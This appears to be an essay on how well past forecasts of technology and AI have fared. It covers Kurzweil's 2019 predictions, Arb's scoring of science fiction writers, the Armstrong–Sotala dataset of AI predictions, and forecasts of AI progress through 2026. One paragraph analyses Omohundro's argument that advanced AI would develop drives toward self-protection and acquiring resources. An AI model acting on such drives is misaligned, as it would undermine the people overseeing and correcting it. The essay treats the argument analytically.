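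Armstrong's data suggest that Rennie exaggerates the problem. Assessors chose "cannot decide" only about a tenth of the time in both exercises. They also agreed fairly well about the forecasts for 2019. On the five-point scale, the average standard deviation between assessors was 0.97, whereas an even split between "true" and "false" would give 2. Many forecasts were clear enough to be judged false, such as the one that most text would be created by speech recognition by 2009.

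### Luu's 7%

Luu's score differs from Kurzweil's partly because they scored different forecasts. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86% figure and cited a list on Wikipedia. Luu scored that list, which includes forecasts for dates from 1985 to 2019, and found that 4 of 59 had come true. Counting some doubtful cases would have raised the score to 7 of 62.

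He read each item literally. For example, he rejected the forecast that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019, because neural networks were widely used but genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, were not. He declined to score the forecast of a cheap computer as powerful as the brain because he considers raw operations per second a meaningless measure.

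Luu's approach is weakened by his scoring Wikipedia's paraphrases instead of Kurzweil's own sentences. Some paraphrases made the forecasts harder to meet. The book says that lattices of nanotubes, which are tiny carbon cylinders, would be "a prevalent form" of computer circuit by 2019, but Luu's list calls them the dominant form. Other paraphrases made the forecasts easier. The book says that most computing would be devoted to neural networks and genetic algorithms, a much stronger claim than the list's "wide use". Correcting the wording would change some verdicts but could hardly raise the score from 7% to anywhere near 86%.

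Luu argues that Kurzweil's correct forecasts were mostly safe ones, such as that the world economy wouldn't collapse and that cochlear implants would be widely used. This is a reply to Kurzweil's admirers, who often say that a low score is respectable for someone who makes such bold forecasts. Armstrong's results for 2019 support Luu. The two statements with the best scores were that an underclass would still exist, and that people would use strong encryption while privacy remained a major political issue. Armstrong defends both as less obvious in 1999 than they seem now, which is a fair defense of the second, because it also said that databases would record nearly everything people did.

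Luu also criticised how people used Armstrong's percentages, which count votes rather than forecasts. Not everyone voted on every statement. He preferred to average the votes on each statement, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, and round the result. A LessWrong user then removed the nine assessors who had skipped the most statements and tried several rules for combining the remaining votes.

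| Rule for calling a 2019 statement true | Statements that pass, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Average vote below 1.5 (Luu's rule) | 3 |
| Middle vote is "true" | 6 |
| Average vote below 2 | 8 |
| "True" is the most common vote | 14 |

The same votes therefore give a success rate between 3% and 13%. Luu's rule is the least convincing of the four, because an average below 1.5 requires near-unanimity, and a few people who misread a statement can push its average above that threshold. The rule also makes it just as hard for a statement to count as false. Only 32 of the 105 statements averaged 4.5 or more, although more than half of all votes were "false". For the statement about cochlear implants, "true" was the most common vote, but the average was about 2.5 because many assessors interpreted "widely used" differently.

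### Which subjects did better

The most extreme scores in 2020 tended to cluster by subject, and statements about interfaces did worst. The assessors were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. The other four were about meeting people in virtual reality, including claims that touch would be fully convincing and that many people would prefer virtual contact even with a partner who was nearby.

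The brain science statement with the most "cannot decide" votes was that people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions. Anatomists had long known this, so it was hardly a forecast. Statements about society did best, while those about computing had mixed results. Assessors disagreed sharply about whether electronic memory had fully replaced spinning disks, although data centres were still buying disks in large numbers.

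A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but predicted software much better. Speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had only just become good enough by 2019, and the commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted this from the methods of 1999. Progress since then has strengthened that argument. The table gives updated assessments of some forecasts that looked wrong in 2019.

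| Subject | Forecast for 2019, shortened | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Nanotube circuits are prevalent | Still false |
| Interfaces | People talk and gesture to computers instead of typing | Natural conversation held five years late; typing continues |
| Interfaces | A fully convincing artificial sense of touch is widely available | Still false |
| Brain science | Engineers design neural networks using results from brain scans | Still false for the leading AI models |
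| AI | People begin to have relationships with automated personalities | Held, at most four years late |
| AI | Creative computers emerge in all the arts | Held about four years late |
| Daily life | Simulated teachers do most of the teaching | Still false |
| Daily life | The vast majority of transactions include a simulated person | Still false |
| Daily life | Most roads have automated driving systems | Still false |

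*Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), an item-by-item critique, objected that nobody could download a history teacher and talk to it as they would to a human one. Voice assistants at the time could set a timer or play a song but soon lost track of a conversation. In 2024 OpenAI released a voice mode for ChatGPT that answered almost immediately and let people interrupt it. Anyone with a phone can now talk to an AI history teacher in this way, but people still do most of the teaching in schools, so the forecast about teaching remains false.

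When the forecast about companions came true depends on how a scorer reads the word "beginning". Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner, came out in 2017 and had about two million users within a year, so a generous scorer could count the forecast as on time. A stricter scorer would date it to about 2023, when companion chatbots could hold a convincing conversation and had tens of millions of users.

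Kurzweil's forecast about roads failed partly because he expected the wrong technology. He imagined that sensors and communication equipment along the road would guide the cars. The driverless taxis that now operate in some cities carry their own sensors and use ordinary streets.

When Armstrong published the 2019 results, one reader suggested that Kurzweil might be ten years early, in which case most of these forecasts would be true by 2029. The reader thought it more likely that everything was taking twice as long as Kurzweil expected, which would mean 2039. So far neither pattern fits. Several of the software forecasts came true within about five years, while those about touch, nanotubes and roads are hardly any closer to coming true. Armstrong had expected this kind of mixture.

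Two other forecasts came true abruptly in 2020, when the pandemic moved most teaching and meetings online. The technology had been ready for about a decade, but people hadn't wanted to use it that way, and many stopped when they could. Another reader concluded that what technology will make possible is easier to predict than what people will choose. Kurzweil's curves were about what technology would make possible, but many of his statements about daily life also depended on people's choices.

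### Are other futurists any better?

A score of 42% or 24% means little without knowing how well someone else would have done. Nobody asked a comparison group in 1999 to make forecasts on the same subjects. One reader proposed using a 1998 book by a self-described psychic, who had predicted, among other things, that an average computer would have 128 megabytes of memory in 2008. (Most new ones had at least ten times as much.)

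Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he wanted to know whether long-range forecasts deserved any trust. For comparison, he commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score forecasts by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for entertaining readers, so he wasn't selecting people for having been right.

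Arb's researchers collected 475 files covering about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Contractors scored hundreds of forecasts for accuracy and difficulty, and Arb offered $5 for each error found. Karnofsky focused on forecasts that looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half of theirs right, and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky thought that Asimov's successes were the most impressive and that many of Heinlein's were obvious, such as that there would be no time travel. He called the overall record "fine" and rated Kurzweil's between "mediocre" and "fine".

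Luu thought Karnofsky's scoring was too generous. Karnofsky had left out near misses, which Luu counts as misses. Arb had also marked as "unambiguously right" some passages that Luu wouldn't score at all, including a forecast that something "may well" happen and a series of questions about computers in professional sport. Still, Luu accepts that under stricter rules the three writers would score well above the professional futurists in his own study. This concession leaves intact Karnofsky's main point that thoughtful people can sometimes say something useful about the distant future.

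Luu's critics replied that his rules lose information, because a forecast for 2010 that comes true in 2011 is technically wrong but much more useful than one that never comes true. Another reader was annoyed that Luu criticised futurists for being too certain while refusing to score anyone who said "may". On reflection, the reader accepted that such statements can't establish a track record and that the solution is to give a probability.

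Luu had also criticized Cotra's biological anchors model, which Karnofsky relied on. He originally said that six times as much computing raised the model's estimate of the chance of transformative AI from 34% to 52%. A reader showed that the two cases actually differed by a factor of more than 800, and Luu corrected his article. The mistake doesn't affect his other objection, that someone without deep expertise in chips had chosen the model's figures for future hardware.

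### Big ideas and detailed knowledge

Luu's own study covered the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Most had made forecasts too vague or too distant to score. Of the three with enough scorable forecasts, the business writer Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists and called some of Kurzweil's forecasts "preposterous".

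Luu concludes that such people fail because they apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth or the importance of quantum physics, to subjects they know only superficially. He adds that they rarely study their mistakes. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil expected that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 he had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

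For contrast, Luu chose some forecasters who had done well. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine forecasts right. The economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his bets. In internal memos from the 1990s, Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders described the future of the internet with what Luu calls "uncanny accuracy". Luu attributes the success of Yegge and the Microsoft leaders to detailed knowledge of their field.

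Luu admits that he picked these people from memory, which could bias the comparison. He defends choosing Yegge by saying that Yegge's forecasts stayed accurate after Luu first noticed them. Another problem is that none of the three tried, as Kurzweil did, to date large changes decades in advance. Yegge mostly looked only five to ten years ahead, Caplan usually took the safe side of other people's rash bets, and the Microsoft memos gave no clear dates.

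Luu acknowledges that detailed knowledge isn't enough either. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates, had information as good as Gates's but said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. Kurzweil was an expert on speech recognition. He founded a company in 1982 to build a typewriter that took dictation and expected it by 1985, but dictation didn't work well enough to be widely useful until almost thirty years later.

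## Studies of AI predictions as a group

Famous futurists are a poor sample of the people who forecast AI, since some became famous for a lucky guess or a badly wrong one. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 257 predictions from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They concluded that experts' dates were no better than anyone else's. Part of that conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake, and enough has happened since 2012 to test much of the rest.

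### From statements to dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Kaj Sotala categorised the predictions they found, and Stuart Armstrong converted each dated prediction into a single year. Armstrong explains in *AI timeline prediction data* that he used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or a superhuman kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

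Such rules can distort what people meant. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that someone who predicts AI "within about 100 years" probably means much the same date as someone who predicts it "in about 100 years", but the midpoint rule places the two predictions 50 years apart. The rules also gave a survey of dozens of people the same weight as one journalist's guess.

Most of the 257 predictions had no date because Armstrong and Sotala counted anything that should change what we expect of the future. They distinguished four types:

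| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | A machine will pass the Turing test by 2000 |
| Scenario | If human-level AI is cheap to copy and run, it will cause mass unemployment |
| Plan | Engineers can build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan |
| Issue, or claim about the whole field | Nobody can build AI without a new theory of knowledge |

They also sorted the predictions by method. A causal model predicts a result from its causes, while a non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. The "outside view" treats AI as one more case of a familiar pattern. The remaining methods were philosophical argument and appeals to the authority of experts or non-experts.

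Armstrong and Sotala had a theoretical reason to expect the predicted dates to be unreliable. Psychologists had found that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when they repeat a task often, can split it into parts and soon learn whether they were right. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive meets almost none of these conditions. Someone who predicted in 2005 that it would arrive in 2030 would wait 25 years for a result and then learn from a single case. Forecasters can get around the problem by building a model or making short-term forecasts in the meantime, but a surprising number of those in the collection relied on intuition alone.

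### The twenty-year cluster and the spreadsheet error

Forecasters most often predicted that AI was about twenty years away. The predicted wait was 16 to 25 years in 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled "expert" and in 13 of the 33 they labelled "non-expert". One cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody can prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's career.

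Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts failed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column recording who was an expert. It had a column for the method behind each prediction, where 62 entries were labelled "expert authority". That label described predictions based on an expert's unexplained intuition, including some by non-experts who cited experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons would therefore be counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and three others appeared in both groups.

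Grace thought these duplicates, a little over a tenth of the data, mattered less than the makeup of the two groups, which were such odd mixtures that comparing them showed almost nothing about expertise. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) accepted the error and said it had been found because of the decision to publish the data. He argued that three other reasons for distrusting the experts still held: they disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and the psychology of expertise gave little reason to expect skill at this task.

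These reasons have some force, but disagreement shows only that many experts must be wrong, not that the best-informed ones are. Armstrong and Sotala also thought it significant that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the whole collection. But a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, so those 15 necessarily excluded the long-range predictions.

### What changed in the reanalysis

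AI Impacts cut the 95 dated predictions to 65. It removed survey results, duplicates, statements that weren't really about general AI, some entries collected in a biased way, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing predictions. For each person, it recorded the latest year by which they implied AI was still unlikely and the earliest year by which they implied it was likely, rather than a single date. The medians were 2033 and 2037, respectively.

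The table shows how the groups differed. The first two columns of figures come from Grace's post, and Armstrong calculated them after learning of the error. The medians cover only predictions from 2000 onwards.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in over 75 years | Median year by which AI is likely | People behind the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 | 16 |
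| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 | 6 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 | 6 |

AGI researchers and futurists most often predicted that human-level AI was about twenty years away, while people outside these fields rarely did. However, six people are far too few to establish what futurists in general believed.

Public statements also attract people with something exciting to say. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than statements by similar people, though about half of the surveys it checked showed no clear difference. This selection effect may explain part of AI's reputation for early hype. The dataset's six predictions from before 1980 all put AI less than 30 years away. Since 30 years is the median for the whole collection, this would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that 63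 researchers surveyed by Donald Michie in the 1970s were apparently less optimistic than those six predictions.

### Do people predict AI just before they die?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed the "Maes–Garreau law", named after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Its AI version is the claim that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their lives, in time to save them from death.

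To test this, Armstrong and Sotala estimated the year each predictor would die and compared it with the year they predicted AI would arrive. Only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Armstrong's earlier *AI timeline predictions* (2012) had found 6 of 37. The law also implies that older people should predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (r = −0.017).

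The law is therefore probably false for AI. These tests don't rule out the looser suspicion that people like to predict AI within their lifetimes, since most people who say "twenty years" expect to live that long.

### Judging the argument instead of the person

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, repeated the mistaken finding about experts, but most of their paper is about how to assess an argument. They recommend restating a prediction so that events could prove it false, then looking for the assumptions it depends on. For instance, forecasts that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed often assume without argument that AI needs no new ideas.

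They distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that work and money can reliably produce, and outsiders can often predict how long it will take. Insight requires an unexpected idea. Their example was proving the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody knew how to predict when that would happen. They argued that if AI needed several ideas that difficult, forecasts of its arrival would need much wider margins of error.

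For trends that nobody can fully explain, they suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. The economist Robin Hanson used the timing of past upheavals, such as farming and industry, to predict the date of the next one. But Europe might have industrialised much later if it had had little coal, so Hanson's pattern may depend on accidents. The steady improvement of chips passes the test because it seems to need little more than a market economy and no catastrophe. However, the test wouldn't have warned anyone that Dennard scaling would end, because the cause was physical.

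Armstrong and colleagues applied these tools to five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's 1999 book. The most instructive pair are the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI. The Dartmouth organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. The organisers included some of the world's best computer scientists and divided the work sensibly. Dreyfus had no background in AI and compared it to alchemy.

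The problems proved vastly harder than the Dartmouth organisers thought, even though their credentials and care were good reasons to trust their prediction. Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and he understood why ambiguous language would be so difficult for computers. He was wrong to suggest that digital computers might be near their limit, and this mistake looks much larger now than it did in 2014, because digital computers now handle ambiguous language well. The Dartmouth group correctly predicted that machines could learn to use language, but this took over sixty years longer than they expected.

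In his Chinese room argument of 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. He put no limit on what the program could do, so his argument contains no forecast, but Armstrong and colleagues drew predictions from the intuitions behind it. One was that programs built from symbols with labels such as "red" and "block" would not lead to AI, which proved correct. Another was that a team using brain-like components would, other things being equal, beat a team that programmed ordinary computers. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge this prediction, but it now looks wrong, because even neural networks run as software on ordinary chips.

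The fifth case was Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that almost any advanced AI would develop "drives" to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with nearly any goal. Armstrong and colleagues considered it almost certain that such drives could emerge, but the claim that they very probably would needs further assumptions, because many intelligent people don't seek power or try to improve themselves.

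"The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions" (2014) concluded that predictions from explicit models are better than those from expert intuition alone. Explicit models do let critics identify which number was wrong. But five hand-picked cases are weak evidence that such models predict better, and Cotra's biological anchors model has so far given a worse date than Kurzweil's cruder calculation.

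### The twenty-year guess comes due

A 2005 forecast that human-level AI was twenty years away meant 2025. That forecast failed by a strict definition but was arguably about right by a looser one, such as Legg's minimal AGI. The same forecast made in 1999 meant 2019 and clearly failed. One made in 2010 meant 2030, which may turn out to be slightly late.

The guess deserves little credit for this, because anyone who had repeated it every year from 1950 would have been wrong 55 times before 2005. Forecasts can also cluster at twenty years without each forecaster postponing the date. Kurzweil, for example, has said 2029 since it was thirty years away, which is a riskier forecast than one whose date always moves.

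On the evidence so far, moving the AGI researchers' median forecast from 2033 to 2053 would have made it less accurate. In 2015, though, adding time seemed the obvious correction. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*, optimists' tendency to join the field had probably made experts' forecasts decades too early, especially those of AGI researchers. Muehlhauser (2016) studied old forecasts partly to decide whether repeated hype in the past called for a correction.

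### When the error changed direction

The blog Planned Obsolescence found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. The surprises continued, according to Todd's scoring of forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026:

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
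| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

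The last row is the most extreme, and it supports the warning about insight. Researchers couldn't predict the date of a mathematical breakthrough that was less than two years away. Todd did little better, giving it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Nobody in the 2012 debate seems to have considered that companies might produce insight by grind, spending enough on computing that machines could generate the ideas.

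Some forecasts were accurate, and others expected faster progress than occurred. Developments that company leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months. Events moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on national output or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right, but that respondents underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

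Todd attributes his errors partly to hedging between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. He also hadn't appreciated that, on many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and found his later forecasts more accurate. Psychologists who study expertise would expect this improvement, because forecasters can check their predictions against benchmark results within months. However, this is one person's record over less than a year, and a forecaster who has learned to expect fast progress could predict too much of it if progress slows.

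When Armstrong first posted the results in 2012, one reader compared AI to prophecies of the Second Coming and decided to ignore it. Another replied that distrusting the experts is no reason to trust your own guess, and that people should widen their range of dates in both directions. Armstrong and Sotala also called for much greater uncertainty. A reader who took this advice would have kept a serious chance of human-level AI in the 2020s, while one who only corrected for past hype would have expected it later.
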